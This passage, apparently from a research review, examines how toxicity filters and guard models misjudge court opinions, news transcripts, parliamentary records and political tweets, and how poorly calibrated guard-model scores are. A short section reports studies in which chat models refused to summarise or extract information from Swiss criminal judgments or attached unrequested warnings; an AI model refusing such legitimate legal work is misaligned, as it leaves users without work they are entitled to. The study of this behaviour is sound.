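These scores are also for three sentences, not three whole opinions. *Dred Scott* is very long, and other sentences in it may score much higher than this one. If a developer used Perspective to delete every document with any sentence above 0.5, the filter would remove *Brown*, but it might well remove *Dred Scott* too. The result depends on how the developer combines the sentence scores, and Henderson and colleagues did not run such a rule over whole opinions. The loss they warn about is a real possibility, but they did not count how many cases would be lost.

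### Unfamiliar language or a disputed quotation?

The scores for *Dred Scott* and *Loving* can look like the same failure, but they call for different remedies.

The sentence from *Dred Scott* uses racist language directly, so any definition of toxicity that covers racism should include it. None of the filters labels it toxic with high confidence. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the archaic language may be the cause. The formal register is an equally plausible cause, because the sentence contains no insult of the kind common in comment datasets. Old language can still score high. Toxigen gave 0.78 to a sentence about the supposed difference of the Chinese race from Justice Harlan's 1896 dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson*. A researcher could test the two explanations by rewriting the *Dred Scott* sentence in modern but formal English, and then in modern and rude English, and scoring all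 three versions. If unfamiliar wording is the cause, training the filters on labelled examples of old or formal racism should help.

The words in *Loving* are easy enough to understand, but someone has to decide whether a racist law counts as toxic when a court quotes it in order to strike it down. More examples won't settle that, and if a forum and a court archive decide differently, this is a case of concept shift. Henderson and colleagues present *Loving* as an example of filters disagreeing over such a quotation, but all four scores are above the usual threshold of 0.5, three of them only just, so the filters differ only in their confidence that the text is toxic.

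The scores in the table differ most for the sentence from *Hunter*. Neither explanation fits it, because it is in plain modern English and quotes nobody. Toxigen's score of 0.81 looks like an ordinary false alarm, possibly because so many of the hateful statements in its training data concern minorities and discrimination.

Some disagreement between filters is arbitrary. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) compared toxicity classifiers that differed only in random choices made during training. At least two of the classifiers gave opposite verdicts on as many as 34% of the online statements. The four filters in the Supreme Court study also differ in their data and definitions, so a low kappa between two of them isn't enough to determine how much of their disagreement comes from a real difference over what is toxic.

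Newer classifiers still disagree, even on recent text. Stranisci and colleagues ran three guard models on about 308,000 sentences from a 2024 web crawl, chosen because they mention people's gender or regional origin. Kappa was 0.60 between Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, but only 0.30 between Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard and 0.34 between Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge. Different definitions of unsafe content can explain these gaps in a way that archaic English can't. Among sentences that four older filters had all passed, 69% of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts were for intellectual property or privacy, while 75% of MD-Judge's were in a category for toxicity and the representation of groups. The kappas may be higher or lower on court text.

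### Adding two sentences on each side

All the scores so far are for single sentences. To test the effect of context, Henderson and colleagues took the 5,000 sentences that Toxigen had scored highest and added the two sentences before and after each one, or fewer at the edge of a document. The average score fell by 55 to 57 percentage points (95% confidence interval). They conclude that a longer span systematically lowers the toxicity score, even for text that is toxic under any definition.

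Some of these drops could be improvements, since the extra sentences may show that a judge is quoting a witness. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge this but say it clearly doesn't explain every case, and they give seven examples in an appendix.

| Passage | Category in the study | Selected | Sentence alone | With context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harlan on the Chinese race, in *Plessy* | True use | By hand | 0.78 | 0.03 |
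| Facts of a killing, with an epithet for the gay appellant | True use | By hand | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Quoted tirade blaming Jews for a city's robberies | Mention | At random | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Quoted protest signs with anti-gay slurs | Mention | At random | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Joke that expert witnesses are the worst liars | True use | At random | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Virginia's marriage law, quoted in *Loving* | Mention | At random | 0.82 | 0.40 |
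| Argument about public aid to religious schools | Ambiguous | At random | 0.77 | 0.01 |

Henderson and colleagues picked by hand the two examples that best support the claim. Of the five random examples, three quote hateful text, so the lower score is right under any standard that exempts quotations. The other two, a joke about expert witnesses and a dry argument about school funding, were wrongly scored high, and context corrected the mistake. None of the five is a clear case of context hiding real abuse, but the sample is too small to show how common such cases are, since zero out of five is compatible with a true share as high as 45%.

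The table casts doubt on whether Toxigen was using the context to recognise quotations. The two hand-picked uses of offensive language lost almost as much of their score as the quoted slurs did, and the smallest drop was for the *Loving* quotation. A classifier that had learned to tell use from mention should have produced a different pattern. It seems more likely that the added text outweighed the offensive sentence, or that Toxigen scores any paragraph of legal prose close to zero because such prose looks nothing like its training data.

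The researchers chose the 5,000 highest-scoring sentences, which also makes the average drop hard to interpret. A sentence scores that high partly because of its content and partly because some quirk of its wording pushes the score up. With four more sentences around it, the quirk may have less effect, and the score falls back towards the average. This regression to the mean can produce a large drop even if context has no overall tendency to lower scores.

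To see how large, suppose that single sentences and five-sentence passages both average 0.05, that their scores are equally spread out, and that the correlation between a sentence's score and its passage's score is 0.4. Under a simple linear model, sentences that score 0.95 would belong to passages that average

0.05 + 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.41

This 54-point drop is close to the one in the study, but in this invented case adding context doesn't change the average over all sentences.

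Reversing the experiment would show how much of the drop comes from selecting extreme scores. Researchers could take the 5,000 highest-scoring passages and cut each one down to its middle sentence. If those scores also fell steeply, selection would explain a good part of the original drop. Researchers could also add context to randomly chosen sentences, or choose sentences with Perspective and score them with Toxigen. Henderson and colleagues report none of these checks. Controlled tests that place a known harmful passage in harmless text avoid the problem because researchers choose the passage for its content, not its score.

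Toxigen would flag the *Plessy* sentence if it scored the opinion sentence by sentence, but would pass it if it scored whole paragraphs. For anyone who operates a filter, chunk size can therefore affect whether a passage is flagged as much as the threshold does.

The right verdict on a passage also depends on the length of the model's context window. Henderson and colleagues point out that if a quoted tirade fills most of a 512-token window like RoBERTa's, a model in training receives it without the surrounding judgment and learns from it as if it were direct abuse. They therefore see a case for filtering more strictly than courts do when the window is short, and for moving closer to the courts' norms as windows grow.

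### A privacy tool that flagged nearly everything

In the same study, Henderson and colleagues also tested a tool that removes personal health information from clinical notes. They ran it on decisions from two US agencies that rule on disability claims, the Board of Veterans' Appeals and the Department of Labor's Employees' Compensation Appeals Board. The tool follows HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which does not bind either agency. It found dates in 99% of the decisions, and the name of a medical facility in 96% of the veterans' decisions and all of the Labor Department's.

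Those flags may well be accurate, since a ruling on an injury almost has to say when it happened and who treated it. The tool's definition of protected information was wrong for these documents, and a more accurate tool with the same definition would flag just as many. Physicians' names appeared in about 26% of the Labor Department's decisions but only 0.36% of the veterans' decisions. Henderson and colleagues attribute the gap to public interest in fraud by doctors, which is more common in workers' compensation, so even two agencies doing similar work would need different rules.

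### Nobody has rerun the test on current guard models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the Supreme Court experiments with current guard models. Even without Perspective, researchers could run the other three filters and newer ones on the same sentences.

The question matters more as legal training sets grow. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an open collection of text for training language models, includes 6.7 million court cases, so a filter that wrongly removed 1% of them would delete 67,000. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) describes a legal collection at least ten times the size of Pile of Law.

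*Poly-Guard* (2025) comes closer to testing guard models on legal material, though it uses generated examples rather than court opinions. On harmless examples based on the California bar's rules, the average false positive rate was 90% for Llama Guard 2 and 63% for Llama Guard 4. The original Llama Guard had no false positives, but this is a good result only if it also catches the harmful examples.

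Two studies use real court text, but they test whether chat models refuse to work with it, and a refusal depends on the request as well as the document. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to summarise and translate the 100 most severe extracts from Swiss criminal rulings. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B refused 14.7% of the summaries and Llama 3.3 refused 7.2%, while Qwen3 refused nothing. Gemma 4 refused almost nothing but attached a warning to 26.5% of its translations.

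*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud et al., 2026) used less extreme material, 1,652 paragraphs from the factual sections of 200 Swiss criminal judgments. Llama 3.1 8B refused 19% of the requests to extract key information from these paragraphs, while Gemma 4 and Qwen3 refused at most 0.3%. Llama's refusal rate rose to 40% when the prompt added that the user worked for a national supreme court.

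## Online-comment toxicity scores applied to news and parliaments

The Supreme Court study had no human labels, so it could show that filters disagree but not which of them was right. Political scientists who study incivility, meaning rude or contemptuous political language, have collected human judgments for related kinds of text, and many have measured incivility with Perspective, the comment classifier. Like institutional documents, the news programmes and parliamentary debates they study are more formal than comment sections and often report other people's violence and insults. But these texts are modern and mostly short, so the studies provide little evidence about how classifiers handle old or long documents.

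### Three news programmes rated by people

Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, compared Perspective's scores with human ratings of three American programmes: PBS NewsHour, a news broadcast on public television, and two opinion shows, MSNBC's The Rachel Maddow Show from the left and Fox's Hannity from the right. The 51 transcripts cover the 17 days in February 2019 for which the researchers had transcripts of all three.

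One rater read each transcript and marked the speaker turns that seemed notably uncivil or civil. A research assistant then selected snippets of about 200 words around the marked turns and added others at random, for a total of 219. Two new raters, who didn't know why each snippet had been chosen, scored it on four scales from 1 to 10, such as polite to rude and calm to agitated. The snippet's incivility score is the average of their ratings. The raters usually differed by about one point.

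Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings across snippets. Across transcripts, the number of turns that Perspective scored at 0.5 or higher had a correlation of only 0.29 with the number that human raters marked uncivil. Perspective's count therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in the human count.

The correlation for the snippets is probably higher than it would be for a random sample. Nearly half of the snippets surround a turn that the first rater had picked out as uncivil, and a sample with many clear cases tends to produce a higher correlation. However, truncation may account for some of the disagreement between Perspective and the raters. A 200-word snippet is roughly 1,200 characters, so if the 501-character limit that Hartmann and colleagues describe already applied, Perspective scored less than half of each snippet while the raters read all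 of it.

### Missed sarcasm and a reversed ranking

Perspective's scores barely differed among snippets that people rated below 6. Above that level, its scores rose with the human ratings, but mostly for Fox, where the incivility resembled that of a comment section. One Hannity snippet, which called people in the media "psychos" and "too stupid to listen", got 8.13 from the raters and 0.80 from Perspective. In an MSNBC snippet, the host mocked the president's plan for Fourth of July fireworks by predicting that the president would next claim to have invented rap music. That snippet got 7.63 from the raters and 0.10 from Perspective.

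| Programme | Uncivil turns per transcript (human) | Turns scored 0.5 or higher per transcript (Perspective) | Average snippet rating, 1–10 (human) | Average snippet score, 0–1 (Perspective) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 4.53 | 6.18 | 7.09 | 0.33 |
| MSNBC | 1.24 | 0.29 | 4.97 | 0.15 |
| PBS | 0.29 | 1.41 | 3.87 | 0.17 |

People and Perspective both ranked Fox as the least civil. People ranked MSNBC next and PBS as the most civil, but Perspective reversed those two. Hede and colleagues report the reversal as statistically significant for snippets, although the gap is only 0.02 and the confidence intervals overlap. The reversal is clearer in the turn counts, but these also depend on how many turns a programme has, and an interview has many more than a monologue, which may be a single turn.

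More data would not fix a reversal like this. Averaging over a year of broadcasts reduces random errors, but if Perspective consistently scores one programme too low because it misses sarcasm, and another too high because of its subject matter, a larger sample only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

### Finding the words that raise scores

To find out why Perspective scored civil news too high, Hede and colleagues tested individual words. From each programme, they took the thousand words that contributed most to the differences in average score between programmes. After removing duplicates, they had 2,671 words.

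They then put each word into five short sentences: "We wrote WORD on the page", "They whispered WORD to themselves", "I erased the word WORD from the page", "You didn't write WORD" and "Did he say WORD?" These sentences only mention the word, so none of them is rude even if the word is. The rest of each sentence stays the same, so a high score is probably due to the word.

Two of the researchers picked out 65 offensive words without looking at the scores. Sentences with these words scored 0.48 on average, compared with 0.11 for sentences with the other 2,606 words. Just over half of the offensive words pushed at least one sentence above 0.5. Perspective therefore did more than match words against a list, but it still often failed a very simple test of whether it could distinguish using a word from mentioning it.

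The researchers called an inoffensive word an error trigger if at least one of its five sentences scored 0.5 or higher. They found 50 of these:

- 17 concern identity or prejudice, including "gay", "Muslim", "Jew", "feminism", "women" and "African-Americans".
- 23 concern violence or sex, including "killed", "murdered", "raped" and "sexual".
- The other 10 are a mixture, including "garbage", "brain" and "Dick", which appeared in the transcripts only as a man's name.

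Jigsaw had already modified Perspective to stop it from treating identity terms as toxic, and had measured the problem with sentences like "I am" followed by an identity. The association between identity terms and toxicity still appeared in different sentences, so passing the original test did not mean that Jigsaw had removed it.

Another 325 inoffensive words were sub-error triggers, which raise scores without pushing any of the five sentences to 0.5. The researchers used 742 common words from low-scoring turns as a baseline, and sentences with those words averaged 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A word qualified if its average was at least two standard deviations higher, a threshold of about 0.11. That is low, because it is also the average for all inoffensive words. The list includes "Black", "Catholic", "woman", "child", "she", "your", "police" and "prison", but also "eggs",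 "sleet" and "p.m.", so some entries are probably noise. One such word is unlikely to change a verdict, but many of them can shift a programme's average.

Error triggers appeared in 196 segments from PBS and only 55 from MSNBC, which could help explain the reversed ranking. PBS also had more segments with offensive words, often because a guest used one or reported someone else's incivility. In one, a teacher whose school had suffered a shooting called arming teachers the "stupidest" idea they had ever heard. Hede and colleagues did not test the explanation directly by replacing the trigger words in real snippets and scoring them again. A word has much more influence in a six-word sentence than in a 200-word snippet. The segment counts are also not adjusted for the number of segments in each programme.

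The violent and sexual trigger words are a particular concern for court documents, because a judge can't decide a murder or rape appeal without using them.

### Single texts, groups and trends

Hede and colleagues advise social scientists not to use Perspective to study incivility in political discourse. Whether a study should follow that advice depends on how it uses the scores, because a classifier that is useless for judging single texts can still be adequate for comparing groups.

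Suppose a classifier has recall r and false positive rate f, and a share π of the texts is uncivil. Then

share flagged = rπ + f(1 − π)

If r and f are the same in two groups, the shares flagged differ by (r − f) times the difference in π. The classifier will therefore rank the groups correctly, apart from sampling error, if r is greater than f.

If a classifier catches half of uncivil texts and wrongly flags 4% of civil ones, it will flag 5.4% of texts in a group where 3% are uncivil. Only 28% of those flags will be right, which is too few to justify removing a text because it was flagged. In a second group, where 6% of texts are uncivil, the classifier will flag 6.8%. It ranks the two groups correctly, but flags increase by only 26% when incivility doubles. The classifier would flag almost the same share of the second group, 6.7%, if only 3% of its texts were uncivil but the false positive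 rate there were 5.4% instead of 4%. An analyst needs human labels from both groups to tell whether the second group is more uncivil or its civil texts are wrongly flagged more often.

In the news study, error rates differed between outlets. Sarcasm lowered recall on MSNBC, and reports of violence probably raised the false positive rate on PBS.

For single texts, the results on political language are poor overall. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study by Gervais, Dye and Chin of congressional tweets, in which Perspective's F1 against human labels for incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. Very high scores may be more trustworthy. *Toxicity Begets Toxicity* (2025) found that, in political podcasts, two Detoxify models agreed with Perspective on nearly 93% of cases scored above 0.7. This is weak confirmation, because Detoxify was trained on comments released by Jigsaw, Perspective's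 developer. GPT-4o, which is more independent, agreed on 86% of a set of key segments. These checks concern precision at high scores and can't show how much incivility Perspective missed at lower scores.

Misses also matter when Perspective is only a first filter. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) kept the highest-scoring 10% of comments (0.578 or above) and used GPT-4.1 to identify whom each one attacked. This is a reasonable way to save money on YouTube comments, which are close to Perspective's training data. On the news transcripts, the same cut-off would have discarded the MSNBC sarcasm before it reached the better model.

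### Question Period in the Canadian House of Commons

In *A Gladiatorial Arena*, Alvarez and Morrier (2023) used Perspective to score 122,084 questions and answers from 2006 to 2021 in Canada's Question Period, the 45 minutes a day when legislators question ministers. They averaged the scores by party and week. In their model, the odds of toxicity are about 59% lower for a party in government than for one in opposition, other things being equal. Toxicity also rises as an election approaches.

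The average toxicity score here is 0.054 and the highest is 0.72, so a cut-off taken from online studies, such as 0.7, would flag almost nothing.

Perspective was built for online discussion, so Alvarez and Morrier checked its scores by each labelling the same 500 randomly chosen interventions as toxic or not. The scores correlated with their two sets of labels at 0.44 and 0.41. They call this convincing evidence that the scores match expert judgment, while Hede and colleagues considered a correlation of 0.51 on news snippets a failure. These correlations aren't directly comparable, because yes-or-no labels limit how high a correlation can go and a random sample has fewer extreme cases than the news snippets. Perspective may have done about equally well in both studies.

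The labels were also inconsistent. Of the interventions with above-average scores, one author labelled 65% toxic and the other 24%. Together with the other figures in the appendix, this implies that one author found about three times as many toxic interventions as the other, so no classifier could match both closely.

A correlation over all 500 interventions also doesn't show whether the comparison between government and opposition is valid. That comparison requires similar error rates on both sides, and the validation doesn't report them separately. Opposition members choose the topics in Question Period, so if they ask more often about killings or sexual abuse, trigger words could raise their scores even when they ask politely. The finding that governments are more civil may well be true, but labelled samples from each side would make it much more convincing.

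### Politicians' tweets in 26 countries

A second measure of incivility can also serve as a check. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (Törnberg and Chueri, 2026) studied about 13.8 million tweets by members of national parliaments from 2017 to 2022. It did not study speeches, so its evidence covers politicians' language but not the formal register of a parliamentary record.

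Their main classifier, GPT-4.1, scored each tweet from 0 (civil) to 3 (extremely uncivil). They instructed it to score the politician's own attitude, not the quotation, when a politician quoted abuse to condemn it. Compared with human labels, its precision for severe incivility (a score of 2 or 3) was 0.84 and its recall was 0.65. By its scores, severe incivility rose from about 2.7% of tweets to 5.8%.

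Törnberg and Chueri then reran their model with average Perspective scores. The table gives odds ratios, where a value above 1 means incivility increases with the predictor and a value below 1 means it decreases. Each ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation in the predictor, except for cabinet membership. The outcomes are measured differently, so the direction of an effect is more informative than its exact size.

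| Predictor | GPT-4.1, severe incivility | GPT-4.1, any incivility | Perspective, average toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party's populism | 1.46 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| Party in cabinet | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Time | 1.15 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Country's level of liberal democracy | 0.84 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Party's position to the economic right | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.04 |

The findings that populist parties were less civil and that parties in government were more civil both held. The rise in incivility over time disappeared, and the association between stronger liberal democracy and less incivility reversed direction, with an interval that easily includes no effect. Törnberg and Chueri single out these two failures, but the effect of economic position also became too small to distinguish from zero.

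Törnberg and Chueri attribute the missing trend mainly to Jigsaw's unannounced retraining of Perspective. They attribute the democracy result to uneven language coverage, since politicians in weaker democracies more often tweet in languages where Perspective scores toxic text too low. Perspective can also score text too high. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that it rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Comparing parties within one country and period avoids most of these problems, so Törnberg and Chueri use Perspective only to check the party-level findings.

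These explanations are plausible but untested. Retraining can erase a trend only if different versions scored tweets from different years, and the description of the check gives no scoring dates. Another possible explanation is that an average Perspective score mixes mild and severe language. In the table, when GPT-4.1 counted mild incivility as well as severe, the time trend shrank by more than half and the democracy effect disappeared. Perspective might therefore have missed both effects even with a stable model and perfect language coverage.

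Earlier work used such scores to measure the trend itself. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) applied a classifier, which Hartmann and colleagues identify as Perspective, to 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress and found a 23% increase in incivility over a decade. The increase could be real, but in the invented example above, a 1.4-percentage-point rise in the false positive rate had nearly the same effect. The problem would be much harder in a century of parliamentary records, because vocabulary and customs change along with behaviour. Researchers would need human-labelled texts from each period, all scored with the same version of the classifier.

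### Calls to order in the German Bundestag

Parliaments already label some inflammatory speech themselves. In February 2022, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau told Canada's House of Commons that Conservative members could "stand with people who wave swastikas". The Speaker immediately reminded both sides to avoid inflammatory words. In Germany's Bundestag, the presiding officer can go further and formally call a member to order by name, and the official record includes the call.

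Smirnova, Dan and Mayr (2026), in *Analysing Calls to Order in German Parliamentary Debates*, searched the records from 1949 to 2021 for the standard phrases used in calls to order and checked the matches by hand. They found a call to order in 558 of 958,098 speech contributions. Presiding officers made about 400,000 of the contributions, so there was roughly one call for every thousand contributions by anyone else. Insults to an individual were the most common cause, with 344 cases, and insults to a group or party accounted for another 106.

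These labels are attractive for testing a filter because they apply the institution's own standard rather than a comment section's. That standard covers more than rude words. One call to order followed the statement that the Oder-Neisse border was "the border of peace". The border had placed former German territory in Poland, and West Germany long refused to recognise it. Nothing in the sentence's wording would lead a comment classifier to flag it, and a model trained on the calls to order would need information about the politics of the time to identify why it drew an objection.

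The labels also depend on who was presiding. Smirnova and colleagues found that presiding officers differed in why they issued calls and in how often the members they called belonged to the opposition, and concluded that the practice is partly subjective. Some of the difference may instead arise because the officers served in different decades and faced different members. Either way, the number of calls is a poor measure of change over time. No calls for insulting an individual appear in the three legislative periods between 2005 and 2017, which could mean that members became more polite or presiding officers more tolerant.

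Smirnova and colleagues counted 13 non-verbal causes and 48 spoken ones that they could not find in the transcripts, and a text classifier can't detect either kind. A more serious limitation for testing is that a speech that drew no call may still have been uncivil. If a filter flagged 1% of the contributions by ordinary speakers, including every recorded breach, about nine in ten of its flags would still have no matching call. Someone would have to read those speeches to find out whether the filter was wrong or the presiding officer had let an insult pass.

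## Calibration and false alarms of chat guard models on unfamiliar text

A guard model's score comes from a language model's estimate of its own next word, so it looks more like a probability than Perspective's score does. On chat text, however, guard model scores are often far from the observed frequencies, and the size of the error depends on who wrote the text. The calibration studies below use chat and social media, so they don't include an ECE for institutional documents. A benchmark of financial and legal requests is closer in subject matter, but it measures the models' verdicts rather than their calibration.

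### From a word to a probability

Before a language model picks its next word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a raw number called a logit. To score a text, a program takes the logits for the two possible verdicts, z_unsafe and z_safe, and ignores the rest:

p(unsafe) = e^z_unsafe / (e^z_unsafe + e^z_safe)

The score depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of 2 in favour of "unsafe" gives a score of 0.88, a gap of 4 gives 0.98, and a gap of 6 gives 0.998. Because the formula ignores all other words, the score can hide a model's confusion. If a model puts 3% of its probability on "unsafe", 1% on "safe" and 96% on words that aren't verdicts, the formula still returns 0.75.

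This calculation does not ensure that the score matches how often texts with that score are actually unsafe. Training rewards the model for putting a high probability on the right verdict, so a model that fits its training examples almost perfectly can learn to give its verdict a probability near 1 every time. On unfamiliar text, the mix of texts that receive each score also changes, which can make even a previously well-calibrated model inaccurate in its probabilities.

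### Nine guard models on twelve datasets

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) made the first broad measurement of these scores in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, testing nine open guard models on twelve public datasets of prompts and replies. They capped prompts at 1,800 and replies at 500, probably in tokens, so no input was longer than a few pages.

Their version of ECE compares a model's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right, so a score of 0.05 counts as a "safe" verdict with 95% confidence. Because "safe" and "harmful" verdicts with the same confidence are counted together, underconfidence in one kind can cancel out overconfidence in the other. If half the texts score 0.1 and none are harmful, while the other half score 0.9 and 80% are harmful, every verdict has 90% confidence and 90% of the verdicts are right. ECE is zero,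 but 20% of the flags are wrong, twice as many as the scores imply.

The table gives each model's average ECE, with its lowest and highest dataset in brackets.

| Guard model | ECE on prompts | ECE on replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% (9.0–68.1%) | 22.7% (14.2–29.1%) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% (12.2–34.7%) | 23.2% (12.8–29.9%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% (7.6–33.4%) | 24.0% (11.1–32.3%) |
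| Aegis Defensive | 22.7% (8.0–50.5%) | 26.1% (18.1–30.9%) |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0% (8.2–59.4%) | 19.4% (15.2–25.6%) |
| WildGuard | 14.4% (4.4–33.8%) | 18.8% (12.8–23.3%) |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | 28.0% (15.1–52.5%) |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | 17.8% (13.1–25.6%) |
| MD-Judge | – | 11.4% (7.7–17.7%) |

Every average is above 10%, a level that Liu and colleagues describe as poor calibration. They conclude that guard models tend to be overconfident, although in their appendix they list three of the nine as exceptions (MD-Judge and the two Aegis models). The ranges matter more than the averages for anyone with a new kind of text. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another, so its average is a poor guide to its ECE on a third.

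The worst ECE, 68.1%, was for Llama Guard on prompts from HarmBench, all of which are harmful. Llama Guard missed 49.8% of them. An ECE that high with that miss rate implies that Llama Guard's average confidence was at least 86% on the prompts it missed and at most 64% on those it caught. If an operator had trusted the confident verdicts and sent the doubtful ones to a reviewer, the reviewer would mostly have checked prompts that Llama Guard had already caught.

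On ordinary chat, the Llama Guard models had a much higher miss rate than false alarm rate. In ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the first three versions missed between 50% and 63% of the toxic prompts and flagged at most 5% of the others. On XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which resemble unsafe ones or mention sensitive topics, the false alarm rate fell from 15.2% for the first version to 7.6% for the second and 2.8% for the third, so Meta seems to have made progress on harmless questions that contain alarming words.

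Liu and colleagues also found that prompt length did not explain the high ECE on jailbreak prompts, which people or programs write to get around a model's safeguards. All three Llama Guard versions had their lowest ECE on the longest prompts, and Llama Guard 3's fell from 49.6% on prompts shorter than 200 to 33.4% on those of 500 or more. This is reassuring about medium-length prompts but not about whole reports, where the scores of harmful and harmless inputs can move closer together.

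### The same guard model with different writers

Guard models also have to classify replies from chat models they were not trained on. Liu and colleagues calculated ECE separately for each of ten chat models' replies to jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 to 49.4% on replies from Solar, with an average of 31.7%. Meta had trained Llama Guard on replies from its own Llama models, so familiarity with Llama's style could explain the low ECE on Llama 2's replies.

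Each group has only 33 to 69 replies, and ECE is biased upwards in small samples. If 45 replies fall evenly into the top five of 15 confidence bins, even a perfectly calibrated model will have an ECE of about 9% by chance. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap of 39 percentage points, but it could explain much of the variation among the middle groups.

Replies from different chat models may differ in how easy they are to judge, as well as in style. A model that refuses most jailbreak prompts produces many plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Llama Guard's ECE was 0.0% on replies from GPT-4, which mostly refused, and 39.1% on replies from GPT-3.5. Institutional documents could differ in the same two ways. For example, a file of routine permits is easier to judge than a file of assault appeals, regardless of style.

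Another test suggests that the text around a reply can affect a guard model's verdict too much. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replaced every reply with a blank space. A blank reply is harmless, so a guard model should classify it as safe in both cases. The three Llama Guard models gave "safe" an average probability of about 63% after safe prompts, but between 16% and 29% after unsafe ones. If the same effect occurs with documents, a request to summarise a murder judgment could raise the unsafe score of a harmless summary.

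### Three ways to recalibrate

All three methods that Liu and colleagues tried adjust the scores without retraining the guard model.

Temperature scaling divides both logits by a number T, which the operator fits on labelled examples. With T = 2, a logit gap of 4 becomes a gap of 2, and the score drops from 0.98 to 0.88. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. The larger logit stays larger, so no verdict changes at a threshold of 0.5. Liu and colleagues fitted T on XSTest's 450 prompts and used the same value throughout.

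Contextual calibration needs no labels. The operator feeds the guard model an input with no content, such as a blank space, and treats any preference for one verdict as bias. The operator then divides the probabilities for a real text by those for the blank input and rescales the results to add up to one. Llama Guard gives a blank prompt a 75.5% chance of being safe. If it gives another prompt a 60% chance of being safe, the correction lowers that to 33% and changes the verdict to unsafe.

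This method penalises a guard model for correctly recognising that a blank prompt is safe. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the correction multiplies every prompt's odds of being "unsafe" by 199, which raises a score of 0.02 to 0.80. On OpenAI's moderation examples, the correction raised WildGuard's ECE from 33.8% to 58.7%.

Batch calibration replaces the blank input with the average prediction over a batch of unlabelled texts. This works if about half the batch is harmful. If the average prediction is 2% unsafe because hardly any of the texts are unsafe, the method treats that as bias and multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 49, which would raise a document's score from 0.05 to 0.72. An agency's annual reports are a batch like this, with hardly any unsafe texts. In the tests, MD-Judge's ECE fell slightly, from 9.4% to 8.3%, on a set of replies split evenly between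 safe and unsafe. On a set where about 17% were unsafe, it rose from 7.7% to 22.9%.

These are the averages over all the models in the first table:

| Method | What it needs | ECE on prompts | ECE on replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.1% | 21.3% |
| Temperature scaling | Labelled examples | 20.5% | 19.8% |
| Contextual calibration | A blank input | 21.5% | 26.4% |
| Batch calibration | Unlabelled texts | 25.7% | 21.4% |

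Liu and colleagues call contextual calibration "impressively effective" for prompts, which seems generous. It reduced calibration error for five of the six models, but by less than 3 percentage points each, and WildGuard's error rose by 9.7 points, so the average rose. Temperature scaling was the only method that lowered the average error for both prompts and responses, and its average for prompts benefits from including XSTest, the dataset used to fit it.

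Temperature scaling worked better when the labeled examples came from the same dataset as the test prompts. When Liu and colleagues fitted T on 100 examples from WildGuardMix, a mixture of chat prompts and replies, Llama Guard's ECE on that dataset's test prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%. Fitting on XSTest lowered it only to 26.0%. Llama Guard 2 and 3 also improved more with the WildGuardMix examples.

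This result is the most useful one for an archive, because staff can label 100 documents in a few days. But if 1% of the archive is harmful, a random sample of 100 would contain about one harmful document. Staff would therefore have to add documents that are likely to be harmful, then correct the scores for the actual share of harmful documents in the archive. Even then, with an ECE of 19.9%, the scores would be far from trustworthy.

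### Probability quality on social media in 2026

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two System One models, Jev and Laya. Models of this newer kind take written instructions, as chat models do, but return a choice or a probability instead of generating words. Jev and Laya are general decision models that can do a guard model's job.

Both models estimated the probability that a social media post was offensive or unsafe. In one condition the model received only the post, and in the other it also received five "precedents", which are similar posts with the decisions already made on them. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE), which here compares the model's score with the share of posts that were harmful.

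| Posts | Jev, post only | Jev, with precedents | Laya, post only | Laya, with precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID (Twitter) | 14.9% | 9.7% | 7.8% | 34.6% |
| HateXplain (social media) | 33.2% | 20.2% | 23.0% | 49.5% |
| ModerationBench (Bluesky) | 3.0% | 7.1% | 29.6% | 46.4% |

A different kind of model showed the same instability across datasets two years after the first study. Jev's scores were close to the observed frequencies on Bluesky posts but very far off on HateXplain, where it labelled 81% of posts offensive and annotators labelled only about 42% offensive. All three sets contain short, modern, informal posts, and a court opinion differs from them much more than they differ from each other.

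Institutions often have old decisions on file that they could use as precedents. Precedents helped Jev in two of the three sets but made Laya worse in all three. With precedents, Laya labelled 97% of HateXplain posts offensive.

Mazzoni and Failla also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of harm and the outcome (1 for a harmful text, 0 for a harmless one). A perfect score is 0, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also rewards a model for separating harmful texts from harmless ones. On ModerationBench, Jev's score improved from 0.112 to 0.094 with precedents while its ECE got worse, because it distinguished unsafe posts from safe ones better but its probabilities matched the actual frequency of unsafe posts less closely. That is acceptable for an operator who only ranks documents for review, but one who relies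 on the probabilities themselves has to recalibrate them.

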